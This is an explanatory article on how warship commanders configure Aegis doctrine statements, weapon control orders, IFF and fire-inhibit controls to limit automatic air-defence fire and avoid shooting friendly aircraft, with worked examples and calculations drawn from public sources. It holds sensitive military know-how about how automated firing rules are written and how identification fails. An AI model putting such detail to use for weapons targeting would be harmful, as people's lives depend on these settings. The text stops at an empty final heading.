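# How warship commanders limit automatic weapons fire to avoid hitting friendly forces

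## Automatic air defence at sea and the danger to friendly forces

Naval air defence means finding aircraft and missiles that threaten a ship, or the ships it protects, and stopping them before they arrive. On modern warships, a computer does much of this work. The best-known example is Aegis, an automated combat system that the US Navy first sent to sea in 1983 aboard the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. Several allied navies now use it too. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a design that covers the process "from detection to kill". One radar searches the sky, tracks more than 100 objects at once and guides the ship's missiles, while a command computer connects the radar to the weapons.

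In one of its settings, that computer can fire without a further human order, which matters when missiles arrive faster than a crew can deal with them. But the object on the radar may be a friend. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces. The term does not cover shooting down a civilian airliner, though that is a closely related mistake. In the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003, fratricide caused 17 percent of US casualties, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. That figure covers the whole campaign and is little guide to the risk at sea. A ship's captain guards against automatic fratricide mainly by deciding beforehand which radar contacts the computer may engage and how much of the engagement it may carry out alone.

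### One contact, from detection to assessment

A warship's crew fights from the combat information center, where sailors follow contacts on consoles and control the weapons. One of the fullest public accounts of their roles is a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003). For the thesis, Calfee interviewed air-defence instructors and built a computer model of an eleven-person team aboard a cruiser that directs air defence for a carrier group. Calfee chose the model's probabilities and timings, but its division of labour follows practice.

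Suppose the radar picks up an echo 100 nautical miles away. The computer opens a track, which is a numbered record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. The radar operator reports it, which alerts others. An electronic warfare officer looks for radar signals from the same direction. An identification supervisor sends a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A third specialist checks whether another ship or aircraft has already reported the object over the data link.

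Two senior officers then put the track into one of five classes: friend, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile. A track is unknown if the team has too little information about it. It is suspect if its behaviour looks potentially hostile but there is not enough evidence to class it as hostile. The force tactical action officer, who is in charge of the group's air defence, makes the final decision on both the class and the release of missiles.

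Threat evaluation is a separate judgement of how dangerous the object is and how soon it could do harm. An enemy patrol plane on its way home may be less urgent than an unknown contact approaching the carrier. Calfee's simulated officers look first at contacts that are new, close and approaching. If there is time, the team can radio the aircraft, warn it off, or send a fighter to look at it.

Before a ship fires, someone has to assign a weapon. In a group of ships this means choosing which ship fires, since several ships shooting at one target waste missiles they may need a minute later. The chosen ship's computer works out an intercept course, the missile launches, and the ship guides it towards the target. The crew then assesses the result and fires again if the target is still flying. In Calfee's model ships fire missiles in pairs, each with a 0.70 chance of a hit. If the two chances are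 independent, about one target in eleven survives the first pair and has to be fired at again.

The order of these steps is standard. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for the manuals that explain a ship's combat system, lists detection, entry, tracking, identification, threat evaluation and the pairing of threats with weapons. The steps are hard because there is so little time for them. Phillips, in *Battle Group Operations* (1981), written at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped to develop Aegis, described a missile launched from 100 nautical miles away at three times the speed of sound, which would reach its target in about three minutes. The group has to fit everything from the first radar track to a possible second shot into that time, and in a heavy attack it may have to run several dozen such sequences at once. A cautious officer in Calfee's model takes up to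 30 seconds, a sixth of the missile's flight time, to classify a single contact.

### How a track gets its identity

Identification is the step that determines whether a ship fires on friendly forces. A radar echo does not show which side a contact belongs to, so the crew and the computer combine several sources to identify it, each of which can fail in a different way.

The quickest way to identify an aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the ship transmits a coded query and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Civil and military aircraft share some reply modes, including one that air traffic controllers use and one that reports altitude. Other modes are military, and the important one here is encrypted. Calfee describes Mode 4, which has since been succeeded by Mode 5. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is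 much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be off or broken, its codes may be out of date, or the ship's own equipment may be faulty. An enemy can also appear friendly in the unencrypted modes, because a pilot can change the codes.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual, which warns that a missing reply may well be due to faulty equipment and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A friendly aircraft with faulty equipment could therefore be fired on if there is no time to inspect it.

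US and allied ships and aircraft share their positions and identities over a data link called Link 16. An aircraft on the network reports its position, and the ship matches the report with what its own radar shows. The match can go wrong even when the link works, because each ship measures positions in its own frame of reference. Unless the frames are aligned, a process the Navy calls gridlock, a friend's report and its radar echo can appear as two different objects. The link can also drop out. In the weeks before the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024, Link 16 had regular outages and IFF faults went essentially unaddressed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

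Radar emissions also help identify an aircraft, because most types carry a characteristic radar that a ship's receivers can often recognise. Calfee treats this evidence as more convincing than an unencrypted IFF reply because the ship measures the emissions directly and an opponent would find them very difficult to fake. But the cruiser's receiver gives only a direction, so the operator has to estimate distance from the signal's strength. The method also fails if the aircraft's radar is off. Some ships can also distinguish aircraft types by the shape of their radar echoes, using the equipment described in the U.S. Navy's *Navy Training System Plan for the Radar Track Discriminator Systems* (2000).

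Course, speed, altitude and point of origin are nearly always available, but they are the easiest evidence to misread. An airliner usually flies high, at a steady speed, on a predictable route, so the computer can label it neutral. An airliner descending towards an airport near the ship fits this pattern less well. Flight data also depend on an unbroken track. According to a passage from the Johns Hopkins laboratory on the naval affairs site CIMSEC, clutter from land, sea and rain can degrade track continuity. If the computer loses an aircraft and picks it up again as a new track, the crew may have to identify it again.

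Calfee's simulation turns these clues into points. For example, a contact scores 455 if it flies very low (100 points) and very fast (100) towards the cruiser (50), comes from an unknown starting point (80), gives no encrypted IFF reply (50), doesn't answer the radio (25) and emits a radar signal that the crew cannot recognise (50). The simulated officers class this contact as neutral at the lowest alert level, suspect at the middle level and hostile at the highest, because the threshold for hostile falls from 600 to 450 as the alert rises. If the crew instead recognises the signal as a friendly aircraft's radar (minus 400), the total drops to 5 and the officers class the contact as unknown at every alert level.

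Calfee assigned the points, and they are not evidence of real Aegis settings. But two features of the model also apply to real ships. Friend and hostile are the hardest classes to assign, so a crew has to work with many unknowns. The sources of identification also do not fail independently. In the model, heavy clutter weakens the radar, the signal receiver, IFF and the data link together, so a friendly pilot cannot count on one of them to make up for the loss of another.

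### Doctrine, orders and the human role

The word "doctrine" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them makes the subject hard to follow. In ordinary military use, it means published guidance for people. The U.S. Navy's *War Instructions 1944* set out shared principles of naval combat because officers who understood them would need fewer detailed orders. *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)*, a set of Navy teaching slides, describes fighting doctrine as the many publications that together form the "how to" manual for fighting a ship.

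In a combat system, doctrine statements are rules that sailors enter at a console for how the computer handles tracks that meet set conditions. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* refers to the manual insertion of doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions". Some rules only send IFF queries, assign identities or clear clutter from the screens, while others prepare or fire weapons. An officer can interpret written doctrine in the light of circumstances its writers never imagined, but the computer applies its rule to every track that meets the conditions, including one that meets them only because of an error.

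Above both stand the rules of engagement, the orders in which higher authority lays down when, and against whom, a force may use its weapons. Within them a commander sets a weapon control order, which can change from hour to hour:

- Weapons free: crews may fire on any track that they have not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only on tracks that they have identified as hostile.
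- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

A friendly jet with a dead transponder, tracked as an unknown, is a permitted target under weapons free. Under weapons tight, it is protected unless somebody wrongly calls it hostile. Under weapons hold, it is safe unless a crew believes it is attacking. These orders bind people, so the crew has to keep the computer's rules consistent with them. A doctrine statement that fires on unknown tracks would break a weapons tight order at machine speed.

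Two further phrases describe the person's role. With a human "in the loop", the computer waits for someone to act before it fires. With a human "on the loop", it fires by itself while someone watches and can halt it. Aegis has settings of both kinds, as does the US Army's Patriot missile system, which Kahn and colleagues compare with it. If nobody acts, whether from overload, distraction or doubt, the ship launches a missile only when the human is on the loop.

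CNA argues that having a person make the firing decision is not enough to prevent fratricide, because in recent wars soldiers who made every such decision themselves still shot the wrong people. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. The argument applies fairly well to a combat information center, where the officer at the firing key usually cannot see the aircraft and relies on the same track data as the computer. If the track is misidentified, an officer who trusts it will approve the wrong shot. The officer can notice that something does not fit, ask a question or wait for another report, but only if there is time.

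### Why friendly aircraft are exposed

A carrier group defends itself in layers. In Phillips's scheme, fighters from the carrier meet attackers 100 to 300 nautical miles away, ships' long-range missiles cover from 2 to 100 miles, and each ship's short-range defences take over within about 5 miles. The layers are meant to keep the fighters and missiles apart, but every fighter must cross the missile zone to return to the carrier in the middle of the defended area. The crossing takes about 13 minutes at 450 knots.

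A friendly jet most resembles a missile aimed at the carrier when it is approaching to land. Both are closing on the ship, and often both are losing height. Many anti-ship cruise missiles fly below the speed of sound, so speed may not distinguish them either. The ways to tell them apart are mostly IFF, the data link and knowledge of the flying schedule.

Navies therefore station a controller, whose call sign in the US Navy is Red Crown, to check aircraft as they leave and return. According to Calfee, the controller verifies each aircraft's identity and mission, confirms its IFF codes and speaks directly to its crew before it may continue towards the carrier. The check works best when returns are orderly, which is harder to achieve in war. Aircraft tend to come back in groups after a strike, when the enemy is also likely to retaliate, so friendly aircraft and missiles can be in the air together.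 The jet that Gettysburg destroyed was in a wave of fighters returning from attacks on targets in Yemen, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken it for an incoming missile.

A commander who holds fire on a real threat may lose the ship. In 1987 two Exocet missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and nearly sank it. A commander may also fire on an aircraft that poses no threat, as the cruiser USS Vincennes did a year later when it shot down an Iranian airliner. A change that only makes the firing rule easier or harder to satisfy reduces one risk but increases the other. If the threshold for "hostile" is lower, fewer missiles get through, but more friendly aircraft with broken transponders are classed as hostile. A higher threshold or an extra check makes those aircraft safer but gives the ship less time to shoot. Better identification can reduce both risks, and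 so can a rule that covers only tracks that friendly aircraft are unlikely to resemble.

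## How doctrine statements limit what the computer may fire on

Each doctrine statement has an "if" part, which lists conditions, and a "then" part, which sets what happens to a track that meets all of them. The statements govern the command and decision computer, which the U.S. Navy calls the core of Aegis. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, lists the conditions they can use, taking the list from a 1987 engineering article by John Gersh:

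- position: range, bearing, altitude or map coordinates
- motion: course, speed, whether the track is inbound or outbound, and how close it will pass to the ship
- the identity that the crew or the computer has given the track
- its IFF reply
- its category: air, surface or subsurface

The ship has measured, calculated or assigned everything on this list. The list does not include whether the object is actually an enemy weapon, because no sensor measures that directly. A captain who wants the computer to shoot down missiles and spare friendly jets has to find numbers and labels that fit the missiles but not the jets.

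### The four settings

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, gives the fullest public account of the "then" part. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, who had earlier commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. The book describes four settings for engaging a track. Manual gives humans the most control, and the captain moves to a setting with less human control by activating one of three types of weapons statement.

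| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track and carries out the crew's orders | Picks the target, works through the engagement and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Completes the engagement and decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Decides whether to fire, and must act before a missile leaves |
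| Auto-Special | Engages and fires on any track that meets the conditions | Watches, and can stop the engagement |

A firing solution is the calculation of where to send a missile so that it meets the target. "SM" stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main anti-aircraft missile. The name Auto SM is misleading because nothing launches automatically in that setting. Calfee describes the missile system at that point as ready to fire once a sailor pushes the button.

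Public sources disagree on how many steps lie between manual and fully automatic. Calfee lists two kinds of weapons statement, Auto SM and Auto-Special, and so do Kahn and colleagues, who used Calfee's thesis as a source. Scharre's later account includes Semi-Auto. The disagreement matters little for friendly fire, because a person still has to act before a missile launches in both Semi-Auto and Auto SM.

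Each doctrine statement has its own setting, so a ship can use several settings at once. In Scharre's example, one statement applies Auto SM to aircraft and another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which may give less warning. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* (Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues, 2005) describes Auto-Special similarly, as a rule for a fast anti-ship cruise missile that the ship detects very close by. Calfee co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently support the thesis, but it is consistent with what Galluch told Scharre.

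Under this arrangement, if the ship wrongly classes a friendly jet as an enemy aircraft, a person must still act before a missile is fired, but the ship can fire without that step if the jet's track meets the conditions written for cruise missiles. The danger Auto-Special poses to friendly aircraft therefore depends mostly on how well those conditions distinguish a jet from a missile, a distinction the crew of USS Gettysburg got wrong in 2024.

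### How a wrong identity reaches the firing rule

Three other kinds of statement do not fire weapons. Calfee explains that IFF statements make the computer automatically query aircraft within ranges and bearings that the crew sets. Identification statements label tracks that fit a pattern of altitude, speed, course and similar data. Crews typically use them to pick out airliners. Drop-track statements keep radar returns that look like clutter from appearing on the consoles.

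According to Kahn and colleagues, a crew can activate the three kinds of doctrine statement separately or together, and an identification statement can label a track as friend, unknown or hostile. The statements are meant to spare sailors from querying and labeling each aircraft by hand and looking at every false echo from rain or land.

The firing statements use these labels as conditions, so an early fault can expose a friendly aircraft to fire even when the computer follows every rule correctly. For example, if a friendly jet's transponder is dead, the IFF statement triggers a query but no valid reply comes back. The identification statement needs a valid reply to assign "friend", so the track stays unknown. If another identification statement labels fast, inbound, silent tracks hostile, the jet becomes hostile. A firing statement that covers unknown or hostile tracks then applies to it.

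A friendly jet with a working transponder may still show no IFF reply. If the IFF statement covers bearings from north to east and the jet comes in from the south, the computer sends no automatic query. The track then shows no reply until a sailor sends the query by hand. A firing statement that depends on a missing reply therefore has to exclude aircraft that have not been queried.

Errors can also help the enemy. In Montgomery's example, the computer combines a track's speed, altitude, bearing and range with a reply in Mode 2, a military IFF mode that gives an aircraft's number, and identifies the track as a US military aircraft. Mode 2 is unencrypted and an enemy can imitate it, so an enemy aircraft that sends a plausible code could be labelled friendly and exempted from the firing rule. A drop-track statement can do similar harm if its conditions are too loose, because a real missile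 flying low over a cluttered sea might fit the description of clutter.

Some US ships pool their radar data and apply one set of identification rules, which a sailor enters at a single ship's console. This prevents two ships from giving the same aircraft different labels, but one badly written rule can put the same wrong label on every ship's screen.

Sailors can correct a track's identity if they notice it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that several qualified people take part in identifying a track and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. With Auto SM, the system waits for a person before engaging, and that person may use the pause to check the identity again. Auto-Special has no such pause, so sailors have to make any correction before the track meets the last condition.

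### One statement and three tracks

This example uses invented values to show the effect of each condition. Suppose a captain activates an Auto-Special statement that sets five conditions for air tracks, and three tracks appear 14 nautical miles away. One is a sea-skimming missile, which flies just above the waves to stay hidden from radar. The other two show the same friendly fighter returning to the carrier, once with a working transponder and once with a dead one.

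| Condition | Missile | Fighter, transponder working | Fighter, transponder dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity is unknown, suspect or hostile | Unknown: met | Friend: not met | Unknown: met |
| Speed is above 300 knots | 540 knots: met | 350 knots: met | 350 knots: met |
| Altitude is below 5,000 feet | 30 feet: met | 3,000 feet: met | 3,000 feet: met |
| Bearing is between 030 and 120 degrees | 075 degrees: met | 080 degrees: met | 080 degrees: met |
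| Range is between 3 and 15 nautical miles | 14 miles: met | 14 miles: met | 14 miles: met |
| Result | Computer fires | Computer does not fire | Computer fires |

The two fighters are flying in exactly the same way, so identity is the only one of the statement's five conditions that protects the fighter with the working transponder. If that transponder fails, nothing protects the aircraft.

The captain can exclude the fighter at 3,000 feet, whatever its label, by lowering the altitude limit to 500 feet. The statement still covers the missile at 30 feet, but it no longer covers a missile diving on the ship from high altitude until the last moments of its dive. The fighter also has to descend below 500 feet to land. If it has slowed to 150 knots by then, the speed condition excludes it, but a damaged fighter returning at 300 feet and 400 knots meets every condition.

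Raising the minimum target speed works less well. A minimum of 500 knots would stop the computer from firing on the fighter at 350 knots, but it would also rule out firing on a missile at 480 knots. The computer could also still fire on a fighter flying faster than 500 knots.

If friendly aircraft return along a known path, the captain could use bearing to leave that sector out of the statement. The computer would then not fire automatically at anything there, including incoming missiles. Scharre warns that an opponent who finds a weakness in an automated system can keep exploiting it until a person notices and changes something. A sector left out for days is a weakness of this kind.

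The captain could instead restrict the statement to tracks labelled hostile. The computer would then not fire on the silent fighter, which is labelled unknown, but it would also not fire on the missile unless an identification statement or a sailor had labelled it hostile in time. The difficult judgement would still have to be made, but at the identification step instead of in the firing statement.

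Shortening the range at which the computer may fire mainly gives people more time to identify a contact. If the outer limit comes in from 15 miles to 8, a friendly fighter takes about a minute to fly from 14 miles to the new limit, and during that minute someone might reach it by radio or find its position on Link 16. An incoming missile covers the same 6 miles in 40 seconds and is then 53 seconds from the ship, compared with 93 seconds if the computer had fired at 14 miles. With less time left, the ship could lose its chance of a second shot.

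Captains usually have more than one statement to consider. Suppose the captain keeps the 500-foot version and adds a statement for diving missiles that covers unknown tracks at any higher altitude. If the added statement uses Auto SM, the computer prepares an engagement against the silent fighter and a person decides whether to fire. If it uses Auto-Special, the computer fires on the fighter, even though the low-altitude statement was written to exclude it. Excluding a track from one statement does not protect it if it matches another, unless the program contains a separate rule that forbids the shot.

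Montgomery interviewed operators from Aegis ships and reports that much of their lack of confidence in the system comes from not understanding how doctrine statements interact. The interviews describe opinions and do not measure how often statements conflict. But the example shows why even a few statements need to be checked together as well as individually.

An outsider can check the logic of a doctrine statement, as above, but cannot work out how often a friendly aircraft would match one on a real ship, because the Navy keeps the figures secret. Calfee had to build simplified substitutes for the formulas for the radar, the IFF equipment and the receiver that detects radar emissions, because the actual formulas are classified. According to Montgomery, how often the radar reports objects that do not exist, or misses ones that do, is also classified. Scharre watched a crew use the system but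 could not record the exact wording of its commands.

### From the review board to the console

Work on the statements starts months before a ship deploys. Galluch told Scharre that a doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, considers the missions ahead, intelligence assessments and information about the region. The board recommends a set of statements and the captain approves them. A destroyer in the Western Pacific might carry different statements from one in the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles behave differently.

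The combat system manual supplies much of the technical information. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the specification for such manuals, requires a volume on capabilities and limitations that senior personnel can use to develop the ship's doctrine. The volume must cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, the effects of weather, sea state and land background, and what the system can still do when equipment is degraded. With narrow exceptions, it may not recommend how to use the system in a tactical situation. A board can therefore learn from the manual how a coastline affects the radar, but the board has to choose the altitude limit near that coast.

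Montgomery adds that crews write both general statements and statements for particular threats, and that they should update both when the ship moves to another area. The computer will keep applying an old statement in new waters, so somebody on board has to recognise when a speed limit chosen for one country's missiles, or a sector chosen for one carrier's flight path, no longer fits.

On arrival, the crew tests the statements against whatever is actually flying nearby. This is safe because a hardware switch, called the fire inhibit switch, sits between the software and the weapons. None of the ship's weapons can fire until a key is inserted in the switch and turned to the right. Inserting the key turns on a red light, and turning it changes the light to green. Galluch told Scharre that with the switch at red, or the key removed, no voltage can reach a missile to launch it.

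The crew can then run the radar for some time with the statements active and see which tracks the computer would have engaged. If an airliner on its regular route meets the conditions of a firing statement, the crew can tighten them. The test can also reveal false contacts, which Montgomery says may appear on radar in turbulent air or near a coast.

Peacetime traffic limits what the test can show, as Scharre points out. In war, the aircraft are different and fly differently, some have damaged equipment, and the enemy is trying to confuse the ship. The statement in the worked example could pass this test. If every friendly jet that flew past had a working transponder, the computer would correctly ignore them all, and the crew would not learn that the statement depended entirely on the transponder. The crew would have to add a simulated friendly aircraft that gives no IFF reply, or ask a pilot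 to switch the transponder off, to find that out.

Crews also sort the statements into packages. Non-saturation statements are for when operators have time to evaluate each threat carefully, and saturation statements are for attacks with too many threats for them to keep up. Galluch described testing how statements overlap and whether together they defend the ship as intended, then grouping them so that a single button activates them all. The captain can also activate them one at a time.

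The single button helps a crew under heavy attack, which has no time to go through a list. But it also activates several rules at once, and any one of them may cover a track that the others exclude. The overlap tests matter most for the saturation package, because Galluch saw a place for Auto-Special there, in what he called a "kill or be killed" situation.

### Who activates a statement, and when

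Only the captain has the authority to activate weapons statements. The captain may delegate that authority in advance, but only in writing, to the tactical action officer, who runs the combat information center during a watch. Scharre calls an active statement a form of predelegation too, because the captain has decided beforehand how the ship will respond to certain threats. A captain can combine the two by authorizing an officer in writing to activate a statement that lets the computer fire.

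A captain can leave a weapons statement inactive because the crew can activate it in seconds if they have already built and tested it. Galluch said that a ship does not sail around with weapons statements active unless its crew expects a fight, and that he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with none active, provided they were ready. Keeping a statement inactive protects friendly aircraft more completely than any of its conditions, because an inactive statement cannot cause an accident.

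Galluch supported having automatic statements because a watch of ten or twelve people may be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. He thought manual control worked well against one or two threats, but with more than that, he said, "You can miss things coming in."

Montgomery's 2019 account describes a Navy even more reluctant to let the computer fire. Aegis can detect, classify and engage a target by itself, but the Navy deliberately interrupts that sequence for a human decision before the engagement, using both the doctrine statements and the fire inhibit switch. Operators explained that they regarded the decision to use lethal force as part of the commanding officer's responsibility and did not trust the system enough to let it fire alone.

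Rich Calabrese, a director at Aegis developer Lockheed Martin, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* that the system could in theory have operated fully autonomously from the beginning, and that crews choose how far to trust it. He expected crews to rely on automation more because engagements happen too fast for an operator to take part in each one. He thought operators would increasingly use "command by negation", letting the computer proceed and stepping in only to veto.

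The company has an interest in customers trusting its product, and Montgomery's interviews reflect the habits of a navy that had mostly been at peace. The two accounts agree that the machine can fire alone and that people decide whether to let it. They disagree about whether a crew will still have time to make that decision against faster missiles. Montgomery shares some of Calabrese's concern. Montgomery's paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer whose switch is off, and the crew has less than five seconds between the alarm and the first hit.

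### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Scharre saw all four settings in use in the training centre's simulator. Galluch played the commanding officer, and qualified sailors sat at the kind of terminals they would use on a ship. They engaged one simulated track at a time.

In manual mode, three sailors built the firing solution step by step, reporting when each part was complete. Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn the key to green, then gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. The whole process took well under a minute by Scharre's watch. After the launch, the officer turned the key back to red.

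With a Semi-Auto statement active, the computer generated part of the solution, and the time to fire fell by more than half. The crew then repeated the exercise with Auto SM, but Scharre gives no time for that run. For Auto-Special, the statement was active and the key was in the switch but still at red. When a track appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before a sailor reported that the missiles had launched. The officer immediately turned the key back to red.

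These times are only roughly comparable. Scharre timed the manual shot with a watch and included the time spent building the firing solution. He timed the automatic shot by counting heartbeats from the moment the key turned, when the track was already on the screen. The demonstration was also a staged simulation that one visitor saw. Every track was a target, so it did not test whether the doctrine statements would have prevented fire on a friendly aircraft.

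The exercise showed how people can keep control in the automatic setting. Scharre saw an officer keep a hand on the key throughout, though he had expected the crew to sit back. The computer chose when to fire only within the few seconds when a person had enabled firing. Scharre concluded that the crew respected the automation but did not trust it.

That control is weaker in the kind of attack for which the Navy built Auto-Special. Turning the key to green frees the ship's weapons to fire on any track that meets an active Auto-Special statement. This makes no difference with one simulated threat on the screen. But if ten missiles and a silent friendly fighter are within range together, the officer who turns the key for the missiles also makes it possible to fire on the fighter. And a crew that expects more missiles every few seconds has good reason to leave the key at green.

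### Ways to stop an engagement

A captain who reconsiders automatic fire can switch off the doctrine statement, turn the key on the fire inhibit switch, or abort a missile in flight. Switching off the statement ends automatic engagements under that rule but still lets the crew fire by hand. The fire inhibit switch is more drastic because it prevents every launch. If the crew turns the key to red to protect a friendly aircraft, the ship cannot launch missiles against a real attack until someone turns it back.

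Neither step stops a missile that has already left the ship. In the last part of the Dahlgren demonstration, the crew let the computer fire, and Galluch then ordered an abort. A sailor pushed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar, destroyed in flight.

How much protection the abort gives depends on distance. At an assumed average speed of 2,000 knots, a missile covers 10 nautical miles in 18 seconds. In that time, somebody has to realise the target is a friend, the captain has to give the order, a sailor has to press the button, and the missile has to receive the command and destroy itself. At Dahlgren, Galluch ordered the abort in a demonstration, so nobody had to discover a mistake first. In a real case of mistaken identity, the crew has just fired at a track that its own screens show as an enemy. The abort is most useful when new information,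 such as a pilot's radio call, arrives quickly. It is least useful against a target close to the ship, where Ozkan and colleagues place Auto-Special.

### Close-in guns and allied ships

Aegis crews can adjust an unusually large number of conditions. The Phalanx gun, which many of the same ships carry, is much simpler. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx with Aegis and the Army's Patriot among weapons that have long been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. Calfee describes a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar and fire control, which fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. He describes it as the last defence against a missile that has got past the ship's other defences. Its modes run from completely automatic to manual targeting and firing.

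In its basic design, the gun selects a target by how it moves. Its computer checks whether an object is closing on the ship, whether its speed is within set limits and whether its path could bring it into the ship. The gun sends no IFF query. The crew can choose the mode and adjust some limits, but cannot create separate rules for different kinds of track.

In the worked example, the friendly fighter was safe from the Aegis statement because its transponder gave a valid reply, which produced the label "friend". This gun selects targets only by their motion, so it would treat the fighter the same with or without a working transponder. The fighter is protected by distance, since the gun's range in Calfee's model is one nautical mile, and by a crew that keeps the gun out of automatic when friends are that close.

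The gun's short range also explains its simple design. A missile at 540 knots crosses the last nautical mile in less than seven seconds, too little time for anyone to query it, discuss its identity and give an order. Few friendly aircraft should be flying fast and straight at the ship when they are that close. The main exceptions are aircraft returning to the ship, so the crew has to choose the right mode before they arrive.

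Allied Aegis ships share much of their software with American ones. Calabrese told The War Zone that Lockheed Martin builds the programs for both from a common library and tailors the functions to each type of ship. Each ship still needs doctrine statements with limits suited to its own sensors, weapons, waters and orders, so two allied ships in the same group could run closely related programs yet respond differently to the same silent fighter.

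## What calculations and experiments say about how much to automate

How much a captain should automate depends on the risk of responding to missiles too slowly compared with the risk of firing on friendly forces. Calculations with invented values show which quantities matter most, and experiments give some evidence of how well people check and supervise a computer.

### How many missiles a crew can answer

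Suppose four missiles fly towards a ship side by side at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. If they fly 5 metres above the sea, a radar 19 metres up first detects them about 27 kilometres away, as they come over the horizon. They arrive 90 seconds later. The interceptor needs the last 20 seconds for its flight, which leaves the crew 70 seconds for decisions. If the crew considers the missiles one at a time and takes 35 seconds to decide on each, it can fire at only two of the four.

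The general formula is N = (R/v − f) / d, rounded down. R is the distance at which the ship first sees the missiles, v is their speed, f is the time kept for the interceptor and d is the time one decision takes. The 35 seconds is a reasonable guess, in line with the slowest classifications in Calfee's simulation and with the manual engagement at Dahlgren.

| Case | Seconds available for decisions | Missiles answered, out of four |
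|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 70 | 2 |
| Missiles fly twice as fast | 25 | 0 |
| Ship sees them twice as far away | 160 | 4 |
| Each decision takes 17 seconds | 70 | 4 |

The case for automatic fire is strongest against faster missiles. At 600 metres a second, a missile arrives in 45 seconds, before the crew can finish even one decision. Unless someone has decided in advance, the ship depends on its last defences.

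Earlier detection and quicker decisions would each let the crew engage all four missiles while a person still decides on every shot. An aircraft's radar can detect a low missile long before the ship's radar can, and the aircraft can send the track to the ship over the data link. Semi-Auto saved time at Dahlgren by building the firing solution faster, so Semi-Auto and Auto SM will save little of the 35 seconds if most of it goes to identifying the contact.

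A crew can also make one 35-second decision for the whole group, which releases missiles against all four threats and leaves half the available time unused. Turning the key to green while an Auto-Special statement is active is such a group decision, and it also applies to any friendly aircraft that matches the statement.

The formula assumes that the crew handles threats in a single queue. In a real combat information center, several sailors work at once, but very few people have the authority to release missiles, so the last step probably remains a queue. The crew could deal with all four incoming missiles in turn only if they arrived about 24 seconds apart.

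Interceptors can also miss. At the hit rate in Calfee's model, a pair of interceptors stops 91 percent of targets. A crew that fires at only two of the four missiles lets through 2.2 on average. A computer that fires at all four lets through about 0.4 on average, with a 31 percent chance that at least one reaches the ship.

### How many of the engaged tracks are friendly

Automatic fire solves the time problem by engaging every track that meets the conditions in an Auto-Special statement. In a hypothetical case, a ship is tracking 95 friendly aircraft and 5 missiles, and the conditions fit 98 percent of missiles but only 1 percent of friendly aircraft. On average, the ship would engage 4.9 missiles and 0.95 friendly aircraft, so about 16 percent of the engaged tracks would be friendly.

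The friendly share is so much larger than 1 percent because friends outnumber missiles by 19 to 1. It equals F × a / (F × a + M × b), where F and M are the numbers of friends and missiles, and a and b are the fractions of each that match. If the friendly aircraft match independently of one another, the chance that at least one of the 95 matches is 62 percent.

The share of the computer's targets that are friendly depends heavily on how many of the 100 tracks are missiles. With 50 missiles, the same statement produces a friendly share of 1 percent. With one missile the share is about half, and with none every track the computer fires on is friendly. A captain who leaves the statement inactive until an attack begins avoids the period when the tracks it selects are most likely to be friendly.

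Now suppose IFF fails. The conditions on speed, altitude and bearing still exclude most friendly aircraft, but 20 percent of them now fit the statement instead of 1 percent. The statement therefore matches 19 friendly aircraft and 4.9 missiles, and the friendly share rises to about 80 percent. Because the unchanged statement still catches as many missiles as before, a crew that watched only for missed threats would not notice the problem.

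The captain can respond with narrower limits, such as a lower maximum altitude. If the new limits exclude 95 percent of the friends that now match and 10 percent of the missiles, the share falls back to about 18 percent.

| Situation | Friends that match | Missiles that match | Missiles missed | Friendly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF working | 0.95 | 4.90 | 0.10 | 16% |
| IFF failed | 19.00 | 4.90 | 0.10 | 80% |
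| IFF failed, narrower limits | 0.95 | 4.41 | 0.59 | 18% |

The narrower limits put the same number of friendly aircraft in danger as the original statement did with IFF working. Their share is slightly higher only because the computer engages fewer missiles. But the average in the "missed" column rises almost sixfold.

The size of the jump from 1 to 20 percent is invented, but a large jump is plausible. A fault in the ship's own IFF equipment, like the one USS Gettysburg had in 2024, can remove the protection from every friendly aircraft at once, whereas a dead transponder exposes only one.

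### Weighing missed missiles against friendly losses

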